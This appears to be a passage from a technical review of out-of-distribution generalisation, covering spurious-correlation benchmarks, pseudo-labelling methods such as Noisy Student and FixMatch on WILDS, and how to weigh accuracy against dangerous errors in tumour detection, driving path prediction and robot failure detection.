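Choosing the model with the higher in-distribution accuracy would be a serious mistake here. The choice of training domains also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* reports that adding a domain where colour agreed with the label 70% of the time left a large gap between the worst domain and the typical one. Adding a domain where colour usually disagreed with the label made the gap much smaller, because training then included a case similar to the test.

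Versions of the same benchmark can differ in how severe their shift is. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) used another version of ColoredMNIST, in which ERM scored 13 points below a model trained on grey images when both had 500 examples, but only 3 points below when both had 2,000.

### The dispute over benchmarks with a line

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark cannot show whether a model relies on spurious features if ID and OOD accuracy have a strong positive correlation across models (a "positive line"). Using a spurious feature improves ID accuracy, so if the test reversed the feature's relation to the label, as in ColoredMNIST, models that relied on it more should have higher ID accuracy and lower test accuracy. A positive line therefore suggests that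 the test contains no harmful change of this kind. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions.

Researchers audited leading benchmarks and found that, in most, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy on the new domain. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) names DomainBed and WILDS as the sources of the datasets. It illustrates the danger of trusting such benchmarks with the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a sign of disease. If a new hospital's images also show treated patients, the model can score well there and still miss untreated ones.

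The usual defence of these benchmarks is that many of the datasets come from real applications. If better ID accuracy improves results on later satellite images, harmful spurious features may simply be rare in that application. The benchmark is then useful for predicting average accuracy under similar shifts, even if it can't test how much models rely on shortcuts. Its scores still aren't evidence that a model is safe when a shortcut fails.

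*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* suggests another reason why special methods seldom beat ERM on DomainBed. Colour in ColoredMNIST is a simple signal that changes strongly between domains, so it is relatively easy to detect and remove. The shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features. A method may therefore fail because the spurious features are hard to identify, even if they do some harm.

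Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, challenge the claim that spurious features are rare. Their program, OODSelect, searches an OOD test set for examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the test set. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives an example from chest X-rays, where models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest area.

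A positive line for the whole test set can easily hide such a group. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 75% to 88% on 70% of the patients and lowers it from 60% to 50% on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises from 70.5% to 76.6%. A search over many subsets can also find reversed relations by chance, so a team should confirm a suspicious group on new patients and on models not used in the search.

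Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that researchers prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. However, the absence of a line does not prove that a spurious feature has changed. On Camelyon17-wilds, variation between training runs and the similarity of patches from the same slide could both blur the line. To test for a particular shortcut, a team needs cases in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label, such as collapsed lungs without a chest tube and healthy lungs with one. If 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a tube, a model that detects only tubes will find those 80 and miss the other 20, who may be the ones still waiting for treatment.

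## How pseudo-labelled models have performed on unseen domains

Noisy Student provides the best-known evidence that pseudo-labels and noise can make a model more robust. Later experiments on medical, satellite and wildlife images gave mixed results, and in many of them the test domain was not truly unseen.

### Noisy Student against the same network without it

Xie and colleagues highlighted a comparison between their best model and the previous record holder, a different network trained on 3.5 billion tagged Instagram photographs. It is fairer to compare their model with an ordinary EfficientNet-L2, which is the same network trained without the extra pseudo-labelled images.

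| Test | Ordinary EfficientNet-L2 | With Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-C, mean corruption error (lower is better) | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet-P, mean flip rate (lower is better) | 23.7 | 12.2 |
| Strong adversarial attack, accuracy | 1.1% | 4.4% |

The size of the gains depends on the baseline. Compared with the older record, the gain on ImageNet-A is smaller (22.7 points instead of 34.1), while the gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P are larger.

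Accuracy on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C rose from 66.6% to 77.8%, nearly four times the 2.9-point gain on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The 34-point gain on ImageNet-A is harder to interpret, because accuracy there usually rises by at least eight points for each point gained on ImageNet. At that rate, the ImageNet gain would predict about 23 of the 34 points. Perhaps a third of the ImageNet-A gain is additional robustness, but this is a rough estimate, since the relation may differ for models as accurate as these.

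The adversarial attack changes each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels, in ten steps that are each chosen to increase the model's error. Noisy Student quadrupled accuracy under this attack, but the model still misclassified more than 95% of the images. Under a weaker attack, with one step and a two-level limit, it raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Good results on blurred and foggy images are therefore not evidence that a model can withstand deliberate changes to its inputs.

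### The contribution of the extra images

The student also had far more data than the ordinary network, with 81 million distinct JFT photographs to ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, or about sixty times as many. The robustness comparison doesn't include an EfficientNet-L2 trained on those photographs by another method, so it can't show how much the extra images helped and how much the pseudo-labels and noise did. The experiments that removed the noise measured only ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

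Big Transfer, a network trained on 300 million JFT photographs with the collection's own unreliable labels, reached 87.5% on ImageNet, 0.9 points below Noisy Student. The photographs are evidently very useful even without pseudo-labels. But the comparison is partial, because Big Transfer has almost twice as many parameters as Noisy Student and this score does not measure robustness.

In a broader comparison, a 2022 meta-analysis, Feuer and colleagues tested Noisy Student, CLIP and FixResNeXt-101, an improved version of the network trained on Instagram photographs. The table shows each model's accuracy. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, and Stylized-ImageNet contains ImageNet photographs that a program has repainted in other styles.

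| Test | Noisy Student | CLIP (ViT-L/14) | FixResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.3% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 84.9% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.7% | 87.7% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.6% | 59.6% | 59.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.9% |
| ObjectNet | 68.5% | 67.7% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 83.9% | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 57.0% | 35.5% | 37.7% |

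FixResNeXt-101 did better than Noisy Student on renditions and sketches, so a very large dataset can produce that kind of robustness without pseudo-labels. Noisy Student was far ahead on the two artificial tests. Feuer and colleagues think its data augmentation may have helped on those tests, and suggest that a model like CLIP might also improve with augmentation. That explanation fits the finding that a smaller Noisy Student model lost much of its advantage on corruptions unlike the usual ones.

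Feuer and colleagues conclude that Noisy Student was the strongest model on artificial shifts and that CLIP was the stronger of the two on natural ones. The second conclusion depends on the measure. CLIP has a higher ratio of OOD to ID accuracy (93.8% against 80.7%), mostly because it scores lower on ImageNet. Average accuracy on the five natural tests is almost equal, at 72.4% for CLIP and 71.3% for Noisy Student. On these figures, CLIP is the better choice for drawings, and Noisy Student is better for ordinary photographs or images from noisy cameras.

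BASIC, a larger model trained on images and text, had surpassed these results by 2022. It reached 85.7% on ImageNet and kept 97.3% of that accuracy on natural shifts, which implies an average of about 83% on those shifts, 12 points above Noisy Student. These figures come from BASIC's developers because outsiders could not test the model. Pretraining on images and text has since largely replaced Noisy Student as a source of general robustness, but pseudo-labels remain useful for fitting a pretrained network to a particular task when few human labels are available.

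### The WILDS 2.0 experiments

In 2021 Sagawa and colleagues tested pseudo-labelling on the eight WILDS datasets to which they had added unlabelled data. Besides tumour patches and land use in satellite images, the tasks are to:

- identify animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras (iWildCam)
- estimate an area's wealth from satellite images (PovertyMap)
- find heads of wheat in photographs of fields (GlobalWheat)
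- predict the biological activity of molecules (MolPCBA)
- recognise toxic online comments (CivilComments)
- predict the star ratings of product reviews (Amazon).

Within each dataset, every method that used unlabelled data received the same examples. Sagawa and colleagues chose each method's settings by random search on labelled validation data that came from neither the training nor the test distribution. All methods, including ERM, used strong augmentation on the image classification and regression tasks, which makes ERM a hard baseline to beat.

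The table gives out-of-distribution scores, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. Higher is better, and a dash means there is no result.

| Dataset and score | Source of unlabelled data | ERM | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | Test hospital | 82.0 (7.4) | 67.7 (8.2) | 71.0 (4.9) | 86.7 (1.7) |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | Test period | 34.8 (1.5) | 33.7 (0.2) | 32.1 (2.0) | 37.8 (0.6) |
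| iWildCam, macro F1 | Other cameras | 32.2 (1.2) | 30.3 (0.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 32.1 (0.7) |
| PovertyMap, worst-group correlation | Test countries | 0.49 (0.06) | – | 0.30 (0.11) | 0.42 (0.11) |
| GlobalWheat, accuracy | Test fields | 50.5 (1.7) | 42.7 (4.8) | – | 49.3 (3.7) |
| MolPCBA, average precision | Test molecule families | 28.3 (0.1) | 19.7 (0.1) | – | 27.5 (0.1) |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | Other comments | 66.6 (1.6) | 66.9 (2.6) | – | – |
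| Amazon, 10th-percentile accuracy | Test reviewers | 54.2 (0.8) | 52.3 (1.1) | – | – |

Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The PovertyMap score is the lower of two correlations between predicted and actual wealth, one for urban areas and one for rural areas.

Only two datasets show a clear gain from pseudo-labels, and in both the unlabelled images came from the test domain. To check that bugs hadn't caused the failures on the other datasets, Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on DomainNet, a benchmark where models learn from photographs and are tested on sketches. All three pseudo-label methods beat ERM there, so a developer who had tested only on DomainNet would have expected them to work on WILDS too.

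### Gains at the test hospital

On Camelyon17-wilds, augmentation helped more than pseudo-labels. ERM scored 70.8% without augmentation and 82.0% with it. Noisy Student scored 15.9 points higher than ERM without augmentation, but augmentation alone gives 11.2 of those points without any unlabelled data.

The remaining 4.7 points are uncertain because ERM's results vary widely between runs. Sagawa and colleagues ran each method three to ten times, depending on the dataset. The difference would be about two standard errors with ten runs, but only about one with three.

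The smaller spread may matter more to a hospital than the higher average, because the hospital will use only one trained model. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one run in six would score below 75% with ERM and below 85% with Noisy Student.

FixMatch and Pseudo-Label scored 11 and 14 points below ERM at the test hospital, even though both had trained on unlabelled patches from it. Both scored 91.3% on data from the training hospitals, slightly above ERM's 90.6%. A team that measured only in-distribution accuracy would have chosen either of them over ERM and had a much worse detector at the new hospital.

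SwAV, which learns features by grouping similar images and needs no class labels, made better use of the unlabelled patches than pseudo-labelling did. After further training on the human-labelled patches, it reached 91.4% accuracy on the unseen domain, with a standard deviation of 2.0, almost matching its 92.3% on the training hospitals. This kind of pretraining is therefore worth trying alongside Noisy Student if a team has an archive of unlabelled slides.

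On the satellite images, Noisy Student scored 37.8%, slightly better than SwAV's 36.3%. An ERM model trained with the true labels for the unlabelled images reached 58.7%. Noisy Student closed about an eighth of the gap between ordinary training and training with those labels. The 58.7% is a generous upper limit because that model trained on labelled images from the same period as the test images.

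### Why slow label updates may have helped

FixMatch and Noisy Student both use heavily altered images, yet their results on Camelyon17-wilds differ by almost 16 points. FixMatch relabels every batch from the start of training, while Noisy Student uses labels from a fully trained teacher. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because FixMatch's constant relabelling hurts generalisation.

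The explanation is plausible for a hospital with an unfamiliar stain, where a barely trained network may be confidently wrong about many tumours. But no experiment in WILDS 2.0 changed only the update speed. FixMatch also did very well on DomainNet with the same rapid updates, so they are not always harmful.

### New wildlife cameras and the reply from Okapi

The iWildCam results come closest to showing how the methods perform on unseen domains, because the 819,120 unlabelled photographs come from cameras outside the test set. None of the methods beat ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the labelled and unlabelled photographs may differ too much because they come from different cameras.

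Giving ERM the photographs' true labels raised its macro F1 at the test cameras from 32.2 to 44.0. More varied training data can therefore help at unseen cameras, and the difficulty was in learning from the photographs without those labels.

There is only limited evidence that pseudo-labels help only when the unlabelled images come from the test domain, because the datasets also differ in their tasks, numbers of classes and image quality. A direct test would train a model on the same dataset twice, once with unlabelled images from the test domain and once with the same number from elsewhere.

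In *Okapi*, Bartlett, Romiti and colleagues (2022) challenged the negative result on iWildCam by repeating the ERM and FixMatch experiments with ConvNeXt, a newer type of image network, instead of the original ResNet. The table gives macro F1 at the test cameras, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | ResNet, from WILDS 2.0 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.2 (1.2) | 33.3 (0.3) |
| FixMatch | 31.0 (1.3) | 35.2 (0.7) |
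| Okapi | – | 36.1 (0.9) |

The new network improved ERM by 1.1 points and FixMatch by 4.2, which put FixMatch 1.9 points ahead. That lead is more than four standard errors over three runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This is some of the better evidence that pseudo-labels can help on unseen domains when labelled data is already plentiful. It also shows that a benchmark result for a training method may hold only for the network used in the benchmark.

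Okapi matches each photograph with the most similar ones from other cameras, judged by the network's internal features, and trains the network to give them similar features, without using pseudo-labels. It uses a second classifier, which estimates each image's domain, to help exclude doubtful matches. Okapi's lead of 0.9 points over FixMatch is too small to establish with three runs.

### Regression, detection, molecules and text

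FixMatch's threshold needs a class probability, but an ordinary regression model predicts only a number, such as a wealth index. Bartlett and colleagues explain that the PovertyMap experiments therefore used a simplified FixMatch with no threshold, so the model trained on all its predictions, good or bad. This version did much worse than ERM.

SwAV's pretraining does not depend on the final task, yet it also scored below ERM on PovertyMap (0.45 against 0.49), so the fact that the task is regression cannot fully explain the low scores there. Augmentation developed for ordinary photographs may not suit the satellite images, which have seven colour channels instead of three. Augmentation had no measurable benefit for ERM on this dataset.

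Sagawa and colleagues left augmentation out of the wheat and molecule experiments because they lacked alterations that reliably preserve the labels. Noisy Student therefore ran without its image distortions on the wheat photographs, where it scored close to ERM. On molecules it scored 0.8 points lower than ERM, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. These results would be expected if a student without much noise mostly copies its teacher. Pseudo-Label did far worse on both datasets, so constant relabelling may have caused additional harm.

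The text experiments had less room for improvement. Even with true labels for the additional data, ERM would have gained only 2.8 points on CivilComments and 2.2 on Amazon. Both datasets measure performance on groups or users for which a model does poorly, and Sagawa and colleagues note that ERM can neglect such groups even with many labels. CivilComments also doesn't test an unseen domain, since comments about the same demographic groups appear in training.

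Okapi can handle regression and text because it compares features instead of class predictions, but its gains on these tasks are small. On PovertyMap its correlation was 0.55, against 0.53 for ERM with the same ConvNeXt network, while FixMatch reached only 0.34. On CivilComments it scored 69.7%, against 68.5% for ERM. When Bartlett and colleagues reran the original ERM experiment on that dataset, their score was 1.9 points higher than the published one, a larger difference than Okapi's 1.2-point gain over ERM.

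### Few labels and an absent target domain

Semi-supervised domain generalisation is closer to the situation of a team deploying a model in a hospital it knows nothing about. The model is trained on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones from several source domains, with nothing from the target domain. Researchers usually hold out one domain as the target, train on the others, and repeat until each domain has been the target once.

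Pseudo-labels can help greatly in this setting. *FixCLR* (Son, Rezaei and Liu, 2025) cites the accuracies below, on four datasets, from a 2024 paper by Galappaththige and colleagues. Digits combines several sets of digit images. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home shows everyday objects in four styles, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from four locations.

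| Benchmark | ERM | Mean Teacher | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 29.1% | 38.8% | 66.4% |
| PACS | 59.8% | 55.9% | 76.6% |
| Office-Home | 56.7% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Terra Incognita | 23.5% | 25.0% | 30.5% |

FixMatch more than doubled ERM's accuracy on digits but barely improved it on Office-Home. Mean Teacher, whose targets change more slowly, did much worse than FixMatch on three of the four benchmarks. This is further evidence that slow updates alone don't explain why Noisy Student succeeded on WILDS.

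The large gains probably depend on the shortage of labels. These experiments typically use five or ten labelled images per class, whereas iWildCam has 203,029 labelled photographs in total. An ERM model trained on ten images per class is exposed to little variation even within the source domains, so unlabelled images can add much more. A hospital group with hundreds of thousands of labelled patches would probably not get gains as large as those in this table.

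Newer methods improve on FixMatch by smaller amounts. FixCLR uses pseudo-labels to push apart the features of images from different classes, whatever their domain. It doesn't pull images of the same class together, because images with wrong pseudo-labels would then move towards the wrong class and the model could become confidently wrong. With ImageNet-pretrained networks, FixCLR reached 67.8% accuracy on digits, compared with 60.3% for FixMatch, and 33.8% on Terra Incognita, compared with 28.3%.

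On two harder datasets, with 13 and 15 domains, FixCLR did no better than FixMatch. Both scored 24.0% on ImageNet-R and 24.5% on FMoW. Son and colleagues also tested five methods designed to improve FixMatch's pseudo-labels or produce more of them. On FMoW, all five scored lower than plain FixMatch, between 18.4% and 22.1%. Methods that work with four domains may therefore fail on more varied source data, such as data pooled from many sites.

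Fernando, Kailainathan and colleagues (2026) added several components to FixMatch in *SemAlign*, including stronger image distortions and guidance from CLIP's text encoder. The text encoder turns each class name into a list of numbers, and the image network learns to produce similar numbers for images of that class. With ten labels per class, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 59.9% to 64.6%. On PACS it rose from 77.1% to 81.8%, and about half of that gain came after they added the CLIP guidance.

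They also measured the share of all unlabelled data that had correct pseudo-labels passing the confidence threshold. Several earlier methods had more accurate pseudo-labels than FixMatch but kept fewer correct ones. SemAlign's pseudo-labels were slightly less accurate than those of the best competing method, but it kept correct labels for about five percentage points more of the data, and the trained model was more accurate. FixCLR instead kept fewer but more accurate labels.

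The task training data in these experiments excluded the target domains, but the pretraining data may have included them. Son and colleagues warn that ImageNet weights may carry information about the target domain. The concern is greater for SemAlign, because the web images used to train CLIP probably include paintings, cartoons and sketches. SemAlign's results are therefore weaker evidence of how well it would work on images from a new microscope or with an unusual stain.

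### Liver scans and animal sounds

In *CoSSeg-TTA*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to outline the liver in magnetic resonance scans, using 30 labelled and 330 unlabelled cases from several clinical centres. They first trained a student with a Mean Teacher, then used the student to label 60 further scans and continued training on those labels. The second step raised the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, only from 96.46 to 96.52. The Hausdorff distance, the largest distance between the two outlines, grew from 60.9 to 64.3 millimetres.

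The average overlap rose only slightly, while the worst boundary error (the Hausdorff distance) grew. Both changes may be due to chance, because they come from cross-validation on only 30 labelled cases, and Lou and colleagues note that a single outlier can determine the Hausdorff distance. Still, a large error in one place can matter more than a tiny gain in overlap to a surgeon who relies on the outline.

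The complete system also scored 97.61 on a test set from a new domain and 97.03 on one from the familiar domain. The higher score does not show that pseudo-labels helped, because there is no baseline score for the new domain, and the scans from that domain may have been easier. The system also adjusts itself to incoming scans from a new domain, so its score there measures adaptation, even though the domain was absent from training.

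*MAST* (Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gain outside image recognition. Its detector marks when animals call, and at what pitch, in recordings from an Indonesian rainforest. The researchers had 24 hours of expert-labelled audio from one site and about 662 hours of unlabelled audio. The table shows the effect of two rounds of self-training. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of actual calls detected.

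| Recordings | Self-training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled site and day | No | 0.954 | 0.702 | 0.792 |
| Labelled site and day | Yes | 0.955 | 0.628 | 0.734 |
| Another site | No | 0.756 | 0.317 | 0.447 |
| Another site | Yes | 0.698 | 0.484 | 0.572 |

With self-training, the detector missed 52% of the calls at the other site instead of 68%, but it raised more false alarms. Lowering the confidence threshold can have the same effect, but mean average precision, which covers many thresholds, also rose from 0.257 to 0.392, so self-training did more than trade missed calls for false alarms. The site counts as unseen only if the unlabelled audio excludes recordings from it.

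At the labelled site, the detector's recall fell after self-training and its precision stayed the same, according to Xu and colleagues' figures, although they describe the change as a temporary loss of precision in exchange for wider coverage. Performance did not drop in their second dataset, bird calls from a Spanish national park, where F1 rose from 0.740 to 0.771 on familiar recordings and from 0.568 to 0.643 at another site. A team that updates a detector already in use should check its original sites as well as the new ones.

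The order of training also had a large effect. One round of training on pseudo-labels and then on expert labels gave an F1 of 0.544 at the other rainforest site. Mixing the two kinds of label in one stage gave 0.259, because 84% of the detections were false alarms. Xie and colleagues had found mixing slightly better on ImageNet, where over a million photographs had human labels, covering every class. When the expert labels come from a single day, errors in a much larger set of pseudo-labels can easily outweigh them, and a final stage of training on expert labels alone can help correct what the detector learned from those errors.

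## Checking whether higher accuracy means fewer dangerous failures

A student model can be more accurate than its teacher at an unseen hospital and still miss more tumours there. To check this, a team has to decide how much each type of error matters, then count the errors of each type on data from that hospital.

### From harmful outcomes to kinds of error

Safety engineers have an established way of deciding which errors matter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how developers compile a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They start from the hazards of the whole system, work out how each component could contribute to them, and derive safety requirements for that component. The argument holds only within the operational design domain, the range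 of conditions the system was designed for.

For a model trained on pseudo-labels, the procedure could look like this:

1. List the harmful outcomes that could occur when people use the system.
2. Match each outcome to the kind of model error that could cause it.
3. Give each kind of error a cost, and estimate how often the situations in which it can happen will arise.
4. Measure the error rates on a domain that training did not use.
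5. Compare the candidate models by their total expected harm.

The table applies the first two steps to four systems.

| System | Harmful outcome | Error to count | Score that can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detector | Doctors overlook the spread of a cancer | Slides with tumour on which the model flags no patch | Accuracy over all patches |
| Path predictor in a car | The car drives into another vehicle's path | Predicted paths that pass too close to another vehicle | Average distance from the actual path |
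| Failure detector for a robot | The robot knocks over a bottle and carries on | Failures that the model labels as safe | Accuracy over all video frames |
| Person detector in a car | The car hits a pedestrian | People the model misses or puts in the wrong place | Total number of failures |

The team should set the costs before it sees any results, or it may choose costs that favour the model it already prefers. Hodge and colleagues also want independent testers to verify the model.

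### Calculating expected harm

Expected harm is the sum over all error types of frequency times cost:

H = Σ_k f_k · c_k,

where f_k is how often error type k occurs and c_k is the cost of one such error. For a tumour detector, let π be the share of patches that contain tumour, m the share of tumours the model misses, and a the share of normal patches on which it raises a false alarm. The expected harm per patch is then

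H = π · m · c_miss + (1 − π) · a · c_alarm.

Suppose a new hospital supplies 10,000 patches, of which 500 contain tumour. Model A is the teacher and model B is the student. In the table, a false alarm counts as one unit of harm.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed tumours | 50 | 100 |
| False alarms | 950 | 600 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| Harm if a miss costs 3 units | 1,100 | 900 |
| Harm if a miss costs 7 units | 1,300 | 1,300 |
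| Harm if a miss costs 20 units | 1,950 | 2,600 |

Model B is three points more accurate but misses twice as many tumours. It raises 350 fewer false alarms, each an unnecessary second look at healthy tissue, but misses 50 more tumours. It is therefore the worse model if a miss is more than 350/50 = 7 times as bad as a false alarm, which the team can judge without working out exactly how bad a miss is. A student could easily end up like model B if a confidence filter had removed many correctly labelled tumours from its training set.

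The break-even point depends on how common tumours are. With the same error rates, it would be about 36 false alarms per miss if 1% of patches contained tumour, and about 1.5 if 20% did, so a team should recalculate it with the frequency it expects at the new site.

The decision threshold also affects the comparison. If the team lowered model B's threshold until it missed only 50 tumours, B might still raise fewer than 950 false alarms, which would make it the better model however bad a miss is. The fairest comparison gives each model the threshold that suits how much worse a miss is judged to be than a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as c false alarms and the model's probabilities are accurate, the best rule is to flag every patch whose tumour probability exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 4.8% for c = 20. The rule fails if the probabilities are wrong at the new hospital. For example, if the model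 gives 3% to patches that are tumours 10% of the time, it won't flag any of them at the 4.8% threshold.

The test also needs enough dangerous cases. With 500 independent tumours, the ten-point difference in miss rate has a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points. With only 50, the interval would be about ±14 points, so the doubling could be due to chance even with 1,000 patches.

### Distance errors and collisions in driving

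*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving benchmark that reports both an accuracy measure and a safety measure on shifted data. It uses about 45,000 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In each scene, a model sees how vehicles have moved so far and predicts where they will go next. The models were not trained on pseudo-labels, but the benchmark shows how far accuracy and safety measures can diverge.

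Navarro and colleagues created the shifts by re-splitting existing recordings. One function describes every scene by a chosen property, and a second function decides which extreme scenes to withhold for testing. Training uses 70% of the scenes, validation 15% and testing 15%. They built three benchmarks this way:

- BackgroundAgents withholds the scenes with the most road users that have no influence on the car's behaviour, according to human annotators. The program then deletes those road users from the test scenes, which ideally should not change a prediction.
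- EgoSafeShift withholds the scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores, such as those where several vehicles cross the car's intended path.
- Environments converts road maps into graphs, groups similar ones and withholds the most distinct groups. These turned out to be mainly long, straight roads with few crossings.

A random split serves as the control. Each model predicts six paths per scene. The final displacement error is the distance between the vehicle's actual end point and the nearest of the six predicted end points. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's recorded path. It measures only proximity, since no vehicle follows the predicted paths.

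The table gives test results for the random split, so there is no induced shift yet. The naive predictor uses only the car's own past movement, not the map or other road users.

| Model | Final displacement error | Average error along the path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive predictor | 10.69 m | 3.69 m | 0.046 |
| SceneTransformer | 4.33 m | 1.57 m | 0.069 |
| MTR | 3.32 m | 1.21 m | 0.056 |
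| AutoBot | 2.50 m | 2.45 m | 0.016 |
| Wayformer | 2.33 m | 0.89 m | 0.061 |

Wayformer predicts end points slightly better than AutoBot but has nearly four times its collision rate. Even the naive predictor, which is off by more than ten metres, has a lower collision rate than Wayformer. This can happen because displacement error measures only distance, regardless of direction or surroundings. An error of one metre sideways can put the car into oncoming traffic, yet it scores better than a harmless error of two metres along an empty lane.

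The gap is too large to be a sampling error with several thousand test scenes. However, Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per benchmark, so the results don't show how much the gap would vary between runs. AutoBot's average error along the path is also almost as large as its error at the end, while the other models' average error is less than 40% of their error at the end. Something particular to AutoBot's predictions may therefore explain part of its low collision rate.

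### The quality and stability scores

ControlledShifts condenses five error measures into two scores. For each measure, the program divides a reference model's error by the error of the model under test:

ρ = error of the reference / error of the model.

A ratio above 1 means that the model beats the reference. The score for one benchmark is

r = (1/5) Σ √(ρ_seen · ρ_unseen),

where the sum runs over the five measures, ρ_seen comes from the validation scenes and ρ_unseen from the withheld ones. The final score averages r over the three shifted benchmarks. For the quality score, the reference is the naive predictor. For the stability score, it is the same model trained and tested on the random split. The values below are averages of the published benchmark scores.

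| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |

Neither score is a suitable safety measure, because four of the five error measures concern distance from the actual path and only one concerns collisions. On the random split, Wayformer beats the naive predictor by a factor of 4.6 on final displacement but does worse on collisions, with a ratio of 0.78. Its average ratio over all five measures is still 3.03. Halving Wayformer's collision rate would raise that average by only 0.16.

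Stability can mislead in a different way. AutoBot was the least stable of the four but had the lowest collision rate on every shifted test. Its rate on EgoSafeShift rose by 45%, from 0.022 to 0.032, but the other three ended up between 0.066 and 0.078. Navarro and colleagues warn that relative degradation can be a misleading guide to reliability.

### Why collisions can fall when predictions get worse

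The next table shows how the errors changed between the validation scenes and the withheld ones, averaged over all five models.

| Test | Final displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +13.0% | −5.4% |

On two of the three shifts, predictions became less accurate while collisions became rarer, probably because the withheld scenes offered fewer opportunities to collide. BackgroundAgents removes road users from its test scenes, which leaves fewer vehicles for a predicted path to come close to. The straight roads in Environments have few crossings, so a model may predict the wrong speed for a car without predicting that it will enter another vehicle's path.

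The naive predictor's results support this explanation. It doesn't use other road users as input, so deleting them can't improve its predictions. On BackgroundAgents, its collision rate fell by 12% even though its displacement error rose by 12%. At least part of the fall must therefore come from the change in the scenes.

A collision rate depends on both how often risky encounters occur and how well the model handles them. Suppose another vehicle is close enough to matter in 40% of familiar scenes, and the model predicts a collision in 15% of those, giving a collision rate of 6%. If only 20% of new scenes contain such an encounter and the model predicts a collision in 20% of those, the rate falls to 4%, even though the model handles risky encounters worse. A team should therefore also report collisions per risky encounter.

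The same effect can occur in medicine. A detector that misses 10% of tumours overlooks five in a group of patients with 50 tumours. At another hospital, where a group of the same size has only 20 tumours, a detector that misses 20% overlooks four. The second detector misses fewer tumours per patient, even though its miss rate is twice as high.

EgoSafeShift, which concentrates risky encounters in the test set, has the most worrying results. It caused the smallest average increase in final displacement error of the three shifts, so it would look the mildest by that measure, but it was the only one that increased collisions. MTR's collision rate rose from 0.055 to 0.070, even though the model became slightly more likely to produce at least one prediction close to the actual path.

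### Detectors that label almost everything safe

A model can also score well by rarely predicting the dangerous class. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested eleven vision-language models as failure detectors for robots. Each model received two camera views of a simulated scene and an instruction, such as to avoid the wine bottle, and had to decide whether the robot had violated the instruction. The test contained 250 failures and 250 safe frames. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, gives the accuracy each model would have if only 1% of frames were failures.

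| Model | Failures recognised | Safe frames recognised | Accuracy in the test | Accuracy with 1% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 90.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 60.6% | 36.1% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100.0% | 50.8% | 99.0% |

RoboBrain2.5-8B correctly classified every safe frame but detected only four of the 250 failures. The test has equal numbers of safe and failure frames, so the model's accuracy is close to chance, which reveals the problem. With a realistic proportion of failures, it would have the highest accuracy in the table. Two other models, Cosmos v3 Super and Qwen3-VL-8B, classified all 500 frames as safe.

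The detector that recognises the most failures isn't necessarily the best choice either. On the balanced test, RoboBrain2.0-32B causes less harm than GPT-5.5 if a missed failure is more than 1.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 1% of frames show failures, that threshold rises to about 168, because safe frames, on which RoboBrain2.0-32B raises many false alarms, are then far more common. A robot that stops at most safe frames is of little use, and its operators might switch the detector off.

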